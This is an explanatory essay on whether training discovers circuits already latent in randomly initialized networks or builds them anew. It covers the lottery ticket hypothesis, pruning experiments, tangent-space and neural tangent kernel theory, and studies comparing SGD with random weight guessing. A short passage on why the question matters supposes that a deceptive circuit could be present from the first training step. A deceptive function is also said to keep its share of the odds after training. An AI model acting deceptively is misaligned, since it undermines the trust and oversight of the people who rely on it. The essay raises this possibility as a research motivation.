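# Does training discover circuits latent at initialization or build them new?

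## What it would mean for a circuit to be present before training

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network's outputs are useless. Training adjusts the weights until the network can do a task such as labeling photographs, adding numbers or continuing a text. Researchers who study trained networks sometimes find circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that do one identifiable job, and they disagree about where these come from. Some think the random network already contained the circuit in some sense and training selected it, while others think training built the circuit from parts that did not do that job before. Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a random network to contain a circuit.

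### Weights, training and masks

A network is made of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, the unit's output, or activation, is ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives pixel values and the last layer gives a score for each label, such as "dog". We write θ for all the weights together and f(x; θ) for the network's output on photograph x.

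Initialization means the network's random weights before training, θ₀. The weights are random because if all the weights in a layer started with the same value, every unit in that layer would get the same correction at every step, and the units would stay identical. Training measures the network's errors on a set of examples with a single number, the loss L, and computes the gradient, a list of how fast L changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, repeats this update with a small random batch of examples each time. Each weight's correction depends on the current values of all the other weights, and the rule does not refer to circuits.

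Pruning means deleting weights. A mask m is a list with a zero or a one for each weight. Multiplying the weights θ by their mask entries, written m ⊙ θ, sets the deleted weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining weights form a subnetwork. Since each weight can either stay or go, N weights allow 2^N subnetworks, and 300 weights already allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers mostly prune trained networks, so that they take less compute to run, but masks can also be applied to random weights.

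### What counts as a circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. A feature here is either a unit that responds to some property of the input or a direction, meaning a weighted sum of several units in one layer. For example, InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs, has one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirrored one for heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, then feed into units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

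Later definitions keep the subgraph and add conditions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept and that the feature be causally relevant, so that turning it up or down changes what the model does. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats the network as a graph G and a circuit as a subgraph C with its own function, f_C, which researchers obtain by restricting the network to the parts in C. They often hold everything outside C at a constant value, such as zero. This is similar to applying a mask, but it acts on larger parts of the network.

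The function f_C describes what the parts in C compute when they run alone, which may differ from what they compute when the rest of the network is running too. In a trained network, researchers pick out C because they suspect it drives the network's behavior, and they can test that suspicion. A random network has no competent behavior to drive, so a subgraph could compute something useful in isolation but contribute nothing recognizable when the whole network runs.

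### Selection and construction

John Wentworth, whose post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (johnswentworth, 2021) started a long discussion of this question, described the alternatives as selection and construction. Under selection, initialization fixes a set of candidate models, and training raises the weight of one that fits the data while lowering the others. Under construction, training assembles, step by step, a computation that no candidate performed at the start. Wentworth's example of selection is Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that starts with every possible program and shifts weight toward those that predict the data, without creating new ones. Biological evolution is the contrasting case, because it took a very long time to build anything resembling an agent.

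Gradient descent can be seen as either building circuits or selecting them. Its small, repeated changes to weights look like construction. But a commenter named Vaniver argued under Wentworth's post that each connection in a random network belongs to many overlapping subcircuits, some helpful and some harmful, and that its gradient in effect measures how much it contributes to the helpful ones relative to the harmful ones. On that description, the same changes look like selection among candidates. The update rule alone therefore cannot settle the question, which also depends on what the candidates are and whether any of them already does the job before training.

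The answer matters for unwanted behavior such as deception. If training selects circuits that already exist, a candidate circuit for deception could be in the network from the first step, and a safety method would then be wrong to assume that the network starts out harmless. If training builds circuits instead, developers would have some time during training to steer the network away from the behavior before it exists.

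### Four meanings of "present at initialization"

Suppose a trained network reliably detects dogs in photographs, and someone claims the detector was there before training. The claim could mean any of the following.

- (a) Some unit in the random network, or some direction in one of its layers, already responds to dogs and to little else.
- (b) Some mask exists that leaves a subnetwork which detects dogs, with every surviving weight still at its random value.
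- (c) A dog detector lies in the network's tangent space, the set of functions reachable if the network is treated as linear in its weights around the starting point.
- (d) Nothing detects dogs yet, but some parts are closer than others to what a dog detector will need.

Wentworth finds (a) implausible for dogs because there are too many possible functions. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^(2^n) functions that give a yes-or-no answer, so ten inputs already allow 2^1024, and a photograph has far more than ten pixels. No network will ever have enough units to cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Wentworth grants that a dog detector is more special than an arbitrary function, but doesn't think this makes enough of a difference, and also grants that very simple detectors, such as edge detectors, may well arise by chance. This plausibility argument is not a proof, but it is strong against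 a *reliable* detector and rather weaker against a less reliable one. Vaniver thought the standard should be very low, and it does seem likely that among millions of random units some will respond very slightly more to dogs than to other things. However, that is better described as a head start, as in (d), than as a dog detector.

Abram Demski, another participant, asked why the line should be drawn at a single unit. He argued that if no one unit responded to dogs but a weighted sum of units in the same layer did, gradient descent could easily find that sum. His point seems correct and is why (a) includes directions. Including them also matches how Olah and colleagues define a feature.

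Sense (b) is much easier to satisfy, and a small invented case shows how it can hold when (a) fails. Take a unit that receives four inputs, each 1 or 0, for fur, a snout, open sky and straight edges. Its random weights happen to be 0.8, 0.7, 1.5 and −0.9. A photograph of a dog in front of a bookcase has fur, a snout and straight edges, so the unit's activation is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.6. A photograph of an empty beach has only sky, and the activation is 1.5. If this unit detects anything, it is sky. Now apply a mask that deletes the last two weights. The dog photograph gives 1.5 and the beach gives 0, and the unit has become a passable dog detector although neither of its surviving weights has changed. (A real random network would have no tidy inputs for fur and snouts either. The mask would have to carve those out in the earlier layers by the same means.)

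Before the deletions, the unit did not respond to dogs in any useful way, and the deletions changed what it computes, so it would be odd to say that the mask uncovered a detector that was already working. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) make the same point about small networks that compute logical formulas in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*. A unit's output in these networks depends on sums over many weights, so zeroing some of them changes its whole pattern of responses. The masked network is therefore a new starting state rather than a part cut out of the old one.

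Wentworth takes this further with a thought experiment about a network in which every pair of units has several connections, weighted by powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Keeping only the connections weighted 8, 2 and 1 gives a total weight of 11. With enough such connections, a mask can turn this network into any circuit with the same number of units. But every pair of units starts with the same connections, so it seems wrong to say that the network has anything useful in it. All the information comes from the choice of mask. Wentworth offered the example after Vaniver suggested that Wentworth was overstating how wrong the simple picture is, and Vaniver replied that it seemed right. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2023 review, found Wentworth's view of pruning plausible but asked for more experimental evidence.

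(a) and (b) differ so much because a network has far more subnetworks than units. The number of units grows in proportion to the network's size, while the number of subnetworks doubles with each added weight. Demski's first objection to Wentworth was that, although the number of possible small circuits is enormous, a somewhat larger random network can have enough subnetworks to match it. When Wentworth replied that these subnetworks appear only after pruning, Demski agreed that "contains" had been ambiguous between the two senses. Demski had already conceded that gradient descent might not easily find a circuit that is present in this way. Wentworth doubted that SGD would find it because, while the rest of the network remains connected, no unit in the hidden subnetwork has an output that correlates much with dogs, so the gradient does not favor strengthening those units in particular.

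The tangent space in (c) is built from small weight changes rather than deletions. Slightly changing one weight of the random network changes the "dog" score by an amount that varies from photograph to photograph. This pattern of changes is itself a function of the photograph, and every weight in the network has one. The tangent space contains every function that results from adding a weighted sum of these patterns to the network's original output. If a unit in the last layer before the output responds to dogs, the tangent space contains a dog detector, because strengthening that unit's connection to the "dog" score adds exactly its activation. But the tangent space can also contain a dog detector when no single unit, and no direction in any one layer, responds to dogs. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* proposes that the functions in the tangent space are the candidates from which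 training selects. The set is fixed at initialization, as selection requires, but choosing from it means setting as many coefficients as there are weights, which is quite different from picking a finished program from a list.

Sense (d) is the weakest. Bebchuk and Shavit use the word "scaffold" for places in an untrained or barely trained network that are already close to a pattern the finished network will use. They are explicit that a scaffold is not a finished circuit, since training may sharpen it, move it or discard it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes networks that learn arithmetic on a clock face. Many frequencies compete within each unit, and if all start equally strong, the one best aligned at initialization comes to dominate. For the dog detector, a head start might be a unit that is slightly more active for fur than for brick. Initialization would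 then influence which unit becomes the fur detector, and perhaps how quickly, but training would still have to build the detector. Because this process involves both chance selection and real construction, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether training discovered the circuit or built it.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Much of this vocabulary comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), which makes two claims that later writers have often conflated. The first, the lottery ticket hypothesis itself, is about what exists in a random network. Suppose the full network, trained from random initial weights θ₀, reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples after j steps, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis is that some mask m keeps only a small fraction of the weights and leaves a subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) that, when trained alone with the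 mask fixed, reaches its lowest held-out loss in at most j steps, with test accuracy at least a. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets by first training the full network and then deleting its smallest weights, so the mask already carries information from training.

At initialization, a winning ticket for dogs cannot yet detect dogs, but its random weights let it *learn* to do so alone, at least as fast as the full network. The hypothesis is therefore closest to (d), and does not amount to (a) or even (b). In a popular summary quoted in Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the random network contains a subnetwork "already decent at the task", which training then reinforces while dampening the rest. Daniel Filan objected in the comments that the original paper shows neither of these things. It shows that a certain subnetwork could be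 trained in isolation to high accuracy, but the weights it reaches alone may differ from those it has after the full network is trained.

The lottery ticket conjecture makes the further claim that, when the full network is trained, "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". If it is true, large networks are easier to train than small ones because they contain more subnetworks that could be winners. The conjecture could be false even if the hypothesis held for every network, because SGD may not use a good subnetwork even if one exists. The full network might spread the work of detecting dogs over weights that the mask would have deleted, or arrive at a different solution. Frankle and Carbin called the conjecture untested.

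## The view that training picks out a lucky subnetwork

Engineers have pruned neural networks since about 1990, and by 2015 they could often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate. But when they gave the surviving connections fresh random weights and retrained the small network, it usually did worse than the large one. The small network could evidently represent the solution, but only the large one seemed able to learn it. Frankle and Carbin found that the small network can often learn it too if each surviving connection starts from the random value it initially had in the large network. Frankle said in an interview with Scallan (2026), *Embracing empiricism*, that a network may need no more capacity to learn something than to represent it.

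### How researchers find a winning ticket

The method, iterative magnitude pruning, is simple but slow. Frankle and Carbin first applied it to LeNet-300-100, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Its 784 input pixels feed a layer of 300 units, then a layer of 100, then 10 output units, one for each digit, with about 266,000 weights in total.

1. Draw random weights θ₀ and save a copy of them.
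2. Train the network for 50,000 steps, with 60 images in each batch.
3. In each layer, delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero (10% in the output layer), and record the deletions in the mask.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved value in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network.

Roughly 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain after n rounds, which gives 21.1% after seven rounds and 3.6% after fifteen. Each round discards the trained weights, so only the mask carries over from training to later rounds. Frankle and Carbin also tried pruning just once, removing all the unwanted weights after a single training run. This still produced winning tickets, but at small sizes they learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy than tickets from repeated rounds.

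### What the LeNet experiments found

Moderate pruning made LeNet learn faster. With 21.1% of its weights, it reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than with all of them. Test accuracy was highest with 13.5% of the weights, a little over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. Further pruning reduced both advantages, and with 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,500, the ticket matched the full network's speed and accuracy.

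These results alone could mean that the mask matters and the starting weights don't. To test this, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random weights for it from the original distribution. The reinitialized networks learned more slowly with each round of pruning. Their accuracy fell below the full network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, whereas the winning tickets' accuracy didn't fall below it until 2.9% remained. At about 21%, a ticket with its original weights reached its lowest held-out loss 2.51 times faster than the same ticket with new ones, and was half a percentage point more accurate.

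Half a point is a real difference on a task where good networks make few errors, but it is milder than some summaries suggest. In the LeNet experiments, small networks with newly drawn values did learn, although Frankle told Scallan that such a network "doesn't learn". With either set of values, the pruned networks classified every training image correctly down to about 5% of the weights. The original values made learning faster and improved accuracy on new images.

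It is less clear what made those values lucky. Surviving weights in the later layers tended to start further from zero than average, but drawing new weights from the survivors' own distribution helped very little. The exact values don't seem to matter much either. Frankle and Carbin added random noise half as large as the initial spread of the weights and saw almost no change. Even with noise three times as large as the spread, the tickets still did better than the reinitialized networks. Deleting the smallest weights before any training did even worse than reinitialization, so the size of the weights in θ₀ is not enough to identify the winning tickets.

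Frankle and Carbin tracked the weights while the full network trained and found that those in the eventual ticket moved *further* than the others. The comparison is somewhat biased, as they point out, because the method keeps weights that end up large, and those are more likely to have moved a long way. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the random weights already contained a working, or nearly working, digit reader. The ticket looks more like a good starting point for learning, which is a head start in sense (d).

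### Convolutional networks and the learning rate

The pattern was stronger in convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights across every part of an image. Frankle and Carbin trained three of them, with two, four and six convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. The table shows the best speed and accuracy of each network's tickets relative to the full network, with the share of weights remaining in brackets.

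| Network | Weights in full network | Fastest learning | Largest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 266,000 | 1.6 times (21.1%) | 0.3 points (13.5%) |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

With moderate pruning, Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept or even improved their accuracy when given new random initial weights, so part of the gain did not come from lucky initial values. In the convolutional networks, a winning mask with new weights performed no better than a random mask of the same size. In LeNet it did perform better, probably because the digits sit in the middle of the image and connections to the edges are useless.

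The method found no winning tickets in two deeper networks, VGG-19 (20 million weights) and Resnet-18 (271,000), at the usual learning rate (the step size η) of 0.1. The pruned VGG-19 did no better with its original weights than with new ones. At a rate of 0.01, the original weights again did better than new ones, but the lower rate reduced accuracy. The best Resnet-18 tickets reached 89.5%, compared with 90.5% for the full network trained at 0.1. Frankle and Carbin then tried warmup, raising the rate gradually from zero. With warmup to 0.1, they found winning tickets in VGG-19 with as little as 1.5% of the weights. In Resnet-18, warmup produced winning tickets at 0.03 but not at 0.1.

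Large early steps quickly move the weights away from θ₀, so they may plausibly wipe out any advantage the original values had. If so, the luck depends on both the starting weights and the training recipe, which is also how Frankle and Carbin interpreted it. The luck also matters only under severe pruning. Frankle and Carbin confirmed another group's finding that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights, have the rest randomly reinitialized, and still match the full network after training. In a 2023 thesis, Frankle found winning subnetworks at initialization in small-scale settings, but only from a point early in training in large-scale ones.

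Within these limits the basic finding has held up well. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) kept 10% of the weights, retrained these subnetworks from their original initialization, and came within 1.15 percentage points of the full network, though a winning ticket strictly has to match it. Researchers also found the phenomenon in Atari games and machine translation, according to Facebook AI's *Understanding the generalization of lottery tickets in neural networks*. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) judge that the evidence strongly favors the hypothesis, though they doubt that lottery tickets have much practical use and stress how sensitive the method is to training settings.

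### The argument from scale

According to the lottery ticket conjecture, training a full network finds a lucky subnetwork within it. The idea is appealing largely because it would explain why large networks train easily. On this view, most of a large network's weights turn out not to be needed, but including them raises the chance that the network contains a lucky subnetwork, which nobody could have picked out in advance.

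Kokotajlo (2020), in *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, asked whether the same reasoning predicts that many kinds of network will keep improving as they grow. Abram Demski answered that it depends on how ticket quality is distributed. Larger networks will improve only slowly if very good tickets are hardly better than good ones, but they will keep benefiting from more tickets if a rare few are enormously better than the rest.

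Standard statistics make Demski's point more exact. Suppose training picks the best of K subnetworks whose qualities are independent random draws. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best draw is roughly σ√(2 ln K) above the average, and squaring the number of candidates increases that gap by only about 40%. If instead the chance of a quality above q falls off as q^(−α), the best quality grows like K^(1/α), so squaring the number of candidates squares the best quality.

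However, a commenter called dsj, whose reply appears in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pointed out that the number of subnetworks grows exponentially with a network's size. This seems to imply that larger networks should hold better tickets even without a long tail. Doubling the number of weights N squares the number of subnetworks, from 2^N to 2^(2N), so on the bell-curve formula each doubling would improve the best ticket's lead by 40%.

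That calculation is surely too generous, because the 2^N subnetworks are far from independent draws. They all share the same N random numbers, and two masks that differ in a single weight give nearly the same network. The review adds that larger networks usually get harder tasks, and nobody knows how quickly the smallest adequate ticket grows with difficulty. The calculation also assumes that training finds the best ticket, which is what the conjecture has to establish.

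Frankle and Carbin compared LeNet networks of different sizes, with mixed results. When they pruned large and small networks to the same number of weights, the tickets from larger networks were more accurate. This fits the conjecture, but a ticket from a larger network also spreads its weights over more units, which allows arrangements that a small network can't contain. The larger networks' tickets learned only marginally faster. Whatever the size of the original network, its tickets' accuracy fell back to that of the full network at about the same point, when between 9,000 and 15,000 weights remained.

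A larger supply of tickets could also help by letting the network average them. Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, trained networks to compute y = x² and found that the error fell in proportion to 1/N, where an existing theory predicted 1/N⁴. They proposed that a wider network contains more tickets and averages their outputs, so the errors partly cancel. They have since called their theory questionable, though they stand by the measurements. Even if the theory were right, it would fit the conjecture rather poorly, because the network would be averaging many tickets rather than picking out one.

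The conjecture has also attracted people who study circuits. Some circuits have two parts that are useless without each other, and it's hard to see why gradient descent would begin to build either one. Neel Nanda, who studies how circuits form, suggested that a random network may already contain a rough version of one part, so that building the other would reduce the loss. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* notes that this explanation requires the conjecture and not just the hypothesis. Since there are other explanations for such circuits, their existence is not evidence that the conjecture is true.

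### Tickets that work on other tasks

If training does pick out a lucky subnetwork, or ticket, that ticket might contain the beginnings of a circuit for its particular task, or it might just be easy to train on almost anything. Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) tested this in *One ticket to win them all* by finding tickets with one set of images and training them on another. They used two image networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, and six datasets: clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), two small collections of photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and two very large ones (ImageNet and Places365). They had to reinitialize only the output layer, because the number of labels differed between datasets.

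Tickets from ImageNet and Places365 did nearly as well on every dataset as tickets made for that dataset. Those from smaller datasets transferred less well. The number of categories seemed to matter as well as the number of images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 50,000 training images each, but tickets from CIFAR-100, which has more categories, transferred better. VGG19 tickets also survived a change of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Morcos and colleagues found tickets with SGD and trained them with a popular alternative called Adam, and the reverse, with broadly similar results. (At low levels of pruning, tickets that went from SGD to Adam did worse than random ones.)

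A latent circuit for reading digits can hardly explain why a ticket found with photographs of places also works on house numbers. Most of the ticket's advantage must come from something more general, although tickets made for the dataset itself often did slightly better. The ticket may simply be easier to train, for instance because each layer has a sensible number of connections. It may also contain simple visual detectors, such as edge detectors, which nearly every image task needs. Morcos and colleagues tested only image classification, where such detectors would help throughout, so their results do not separate the two explanations.

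The experiments are also weaker evidence about initialization than the word "ticket" implies. Morcos and colleagues reset weights to their values after one full pass through the training images, or three passes for ImageNet and Places365, rather than to their original random values. The tickets that transferred best had therefore already had the most training, and may have carried over some learned features. The random control had no such training. Its mask was also shuffled across layers, which changed how many connections each layer kept, and a separate test on CIFAR-10 found that this does much more damage than shuffling within layers. Some of the advantage that seems to come from lucky weights probably comes from a good allocation of connections across layers, which is not evidence about any circuit.

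### Whether full training finds the ticket

Several researchers still describe training as a search among subnetworks. Johannsen calls the large network a search space in which training identifies the winning tickets. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) write that where winning tickets have been observed, "practical training resembles identification of a pre-existing subnetwork". They offer this as an interpretation after the fact and acknowledge that the evidence varies with architecture, dataset and pruning method.

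But the pruning experiments do not support this step, because they train the ticket alone. In ordinary training, the other weights contribute to every output and so affect every update to the ticket's weights. Training the full network must have put something useful in the connections that the mask keeps, but that doesn't mean it trained them as a unit.

Kokotajlo defended the inference in a discussion with Daniel Filan. Researchers find a ticket by taking the part of a trained network that survives pruning and rewinding its weights to their initial values. Kokotajlo argued that if the good subnetwork at the end were not the one present at the start, training would have had to destroy the first and build another in exactly the same place. Filan replied that he expected exactly this, because training is long and the weights in a ticket change in response to all the others. Kokotajlo conceded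 the simpler point that a rewound ticket performs poorly before training, and added a note to the post saying that his account had gone beyond the evidence in important ways.

Other researchers have searched for masks directly and found subnetworks that perform well with no weight training. Filan also said he would change his mind if rewinding a trained, pruned network led to those same subnetworks, since he would find it hard to put that down to coincidence. The comparison would need some care, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged. Two subnetworks with different weights could therefore compute the same function.

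The best direct evidence of selection comes from the small logical networks of Bebchuk and Shavit. These networks learn formulas made of clauses, each of which is true when four specific inputs are all on. After training, a neuron that handles a clause has a recognizable pattern of signs across those four inputs, such as four positives, so Bebchuk and Shavit could count how many of the four signs were wrong or too weak to be reliable before training. Neurons that ended up with a finished pattern for a clause tended to start close to having one. Training completed only some of the patterns that started close, and those it left incomplete were mostly on neurons that already had many patterns.

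When Bebchuk and Shavit retrained a ticket alone, the pattern for a given clause often moved to a different neuron, so this selection among near misses did not single out one subnetwork. In one representative run, the full network reached 97.8% accuracy and the ticket 96.3%, but their patterns were arranged quite differently.

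## The view that training picks a function close to the starting weights

In 2021, Wentworth revised the lottery ticket hypothesis so that the tickets are functions in the tangent space rather than subnetworks. The revision drew on a mathematical theory of very wide networks and on experiments suggesting that training resembles a random draw from the functions that fit the data. These two bodies of work are often conflated, but they support different claims.

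### The linear approximation

Let Δ be the list of changes that training makes to the weights, so that the trained weights are θ₀ + Δ. Wentworth's proposal rests on this approximation:

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The left side is the trained network's output on input x, and f(x; θ₀) is the random network's output on the same input. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the output, not the loss, so its entries show how strongly each weight affects the output. The dot means multiplying each weight's change by its entry in the gradient and adding up the products. The right side is linear in Δ, so doubling every weight change doubles the estimated change in output, but the right side can still be a complicated function of x.

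A network with one input and one hidden unit without a ReLU outputs uvx, where u is the weight into the unit and v is the weight out of it. Both weights start at 1. On the input x = 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the approximation is 1 + Δu + Δv. If the correct output is 1.2, gradient descent on the approximation raises each weight by 0.1, and the network's real output becomes 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. If the correct output is 3, it raises each weight by 1, and the real output becomes 2 × 2 = 4. The approximation leaves out the product ΔuΔv, which is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second.

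Other changes would fit the first example equally well, such as raising u by 0.2 and leaving v alone. Many changes also fit in large networks, because each training example gives an equation that Δ must satisfy and there are usually far more weights than equations. In Wentworth's picture, every Δ is a ticket, and training picks one of the many that satisfy all the equations. Training takes many gradient steps to do this, but one step of Newton's method would give the same kind of solution by solving the linear equations directly.

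### Why very wide networks stay close to it

The approximation is more accurate for a network of n such units side by side, where every weight starts at +1 or −1 at random and the summed output is divided by √n so that it doesn't grow with n. To raise the output on x = 1 by 2, each weight has to move by only 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 units and 0.01 with 10,000. The products that the approximation leaves out add up to the initial output divided by n. With 100 units, the error is typically around 0.01, compared with 1 for a single unit. Many small changes add up to a large change in the output, but no weight moves far enough to alter the gradients much.

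Neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory extends this reasoning to other networks. The kernel takes two inputs, x and x′, and returns the dot product of their gradients, ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ), which measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x. For the network with one unit, the kernel is (u² + v²)xx′. It starts at 2xx′ and reaches 8xx′ if both weights rise to 2, which changes how the network generalizes from one input to another. If the kernel stays constant, training is equivalent to kernel regression, an older method that predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples.

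With standard scaling and very small steps, the kernel stays constant as width goes to infinity. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the network's internal representations are then essentially frozen. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the alternative, called the rich or feature-learning regime, hidden units learn to respond to new properties of the input.

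In the infinite-width limit, the kernel doesn't depend on the random draw of starting weights either, so two networks with different draws have the same kernel and neither has a better set of candidates. This rather undermines the comparison with a lottery, because the candidates come from the network's architecture and the distribution of its weights rather than from one particular initialization.

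Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that width alone does not make training lazy. Training is lazy when the loss can fall a long way before the gradients of the output change much. Multiplying a model's output by a large factor α makes training lazy because tiny weight changes then produce large output changes, and the distance the weights travel shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Almost any model will train lazily under this scaling if its output starts near zero. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, dividing the summed output by √m leads to lazy training as m grows, but dividing it by m does not. The lecture notes *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) add that infinitely wide networks outside the lazy regime can outperform lazy ones.

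### Training as a random draw

Wentworth relied on experiments by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compared the functions reached by training a network with SGD with those reached by drawing random weights until a network happens to fit the training data. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same label to each of 100 test images.

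Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks from different random weights and counted how often each function appeared. They also estimated how often each function would appear among untrained random networks that get 10,000 images right. Finding such networks by drawing random weights would take far too long, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks.

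There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of these labelings, or functions, accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random drawing. The two methods' frequencies for these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions found by both methods made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random drawing. The average test errors were also close, at 1.88% and 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two methods for convolutional networks that classified clothing, for a network that classified film reviews and for several variants of SGD.

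If training does behave this way, the training data act mainly as a filter. Before training, each function has some probability of arising from random weights. The data rule out the functions that don't fit, but leave the relative odds of the others unchanged, so a function that was three times as likely as another before training is still three times as likely afterward. Among the functions that fit, the odds heavily favor simple ones with few test errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the main bias toward functions that generalize is present before training. (By the same reasoning, an unwanted function that fits the data, such as a deceptive one, would keep its share of the odds too.)

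But a bias can be present before training without the trained network's circuits being present too. The probabilities describe what a huge number of random networks would compute. A rare one would read digits well, but that doesn't mean any of the others contains a circuit for reading digits. The experiments also compare only labels. Two networks can agree on all 100 images while using different circuits, and training could build those circuits step by step and still arrive at each function about as often as random drawing does.

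The results also don't specifically support the tangent space. When Mingard and colleagues sampled functions using the NTK, the functions they found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability, even with ten times as many samples as SGD runs. The NTK's average error was similar, at 1.69%, but the samples missed many functions that SGD found fairly often. The researchers suspected that the theory's infinitely small learning rate was responsible.

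### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew each of a network's weights uniformly between −1 and 1, repeating until the network classified every training image correctly. In a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang described a version of LeNet with more than 10,000 weights that had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images given 2 to 32 training examples. The guessed networks generalized about as well as trained ones, even though this network is large enough to fit its training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

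Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that don't. The training sets had to be tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A classifier that labels images by coin flip gets 32 out of 32 right about once in four billion attempts.

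The comparison also depended on grouping networks by their loss, after correcting for the size of their weights. Chiang said in the talk that SGD would do much better without this grouping. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the large starting weights Chiang and colleagues used also held SGD back. Such weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes very small as soon as every training image is classified correctly, and SGD almost stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy from these weights, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The smaller weights didn't improve guessing, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights layer by layer doesn't change which label it predicts.

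Random weights that only had to fit 16 images still reached 82.8%, well above the 50% expected by chance. The architecture therefore seems to favor functions that generalize, and SGD seems to add a substantial bias of its own. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network improved SGD but had little effect on guessing, while deepening it made both worse.

The architecture's bias depends on the network's components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) examined untrained networks and found that their bias toward simple functions comes from components such as ReLUs and layer normalization, which rescales the activations in a layer. With other components, an untrained network can be biased toward complex functions instead.

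Theorems now explain part of this. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proved that typical random networks that fit the data generalize if a narrow network could have produced the data. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended such results to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They showed that a small network can be embedded in a large one in so many ways that copies of a good small solution outnumber the large networks that fit the data but generalize badly. For a small network of width w and depth d, a large network of width W and depth D, and n training examples, the chance of an error on a new input is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

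For a fixed amount of data, that bound gets worse as the large network gets wider. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guessing itself can also get worse. They studied matrix factorization, in which a product of weight matrices, sometimes with simple functions between them, has to recover an unknown matrix from partial measurements. With functions such as tanh between the matrices, or with none, widening the network reduces guessing to chance level. They also proved that, without such functions, deepening the network makes guessing approach perfect generalization. In their experiments gradient descent generalized well throughout, so it does something that random choice does not, at least in wide networks of this kind.

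### Solving for the best point in the tangent space

None of these sampling results tests the linear approximation directly. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Wentworth, suggested testing it by finding the point with the lowest loss in a random network's tangent space and comparing the result with ordinary training. With squared error, finding that point only requires solving a large system of linear equations and having some rule for choosing among the many solutions.

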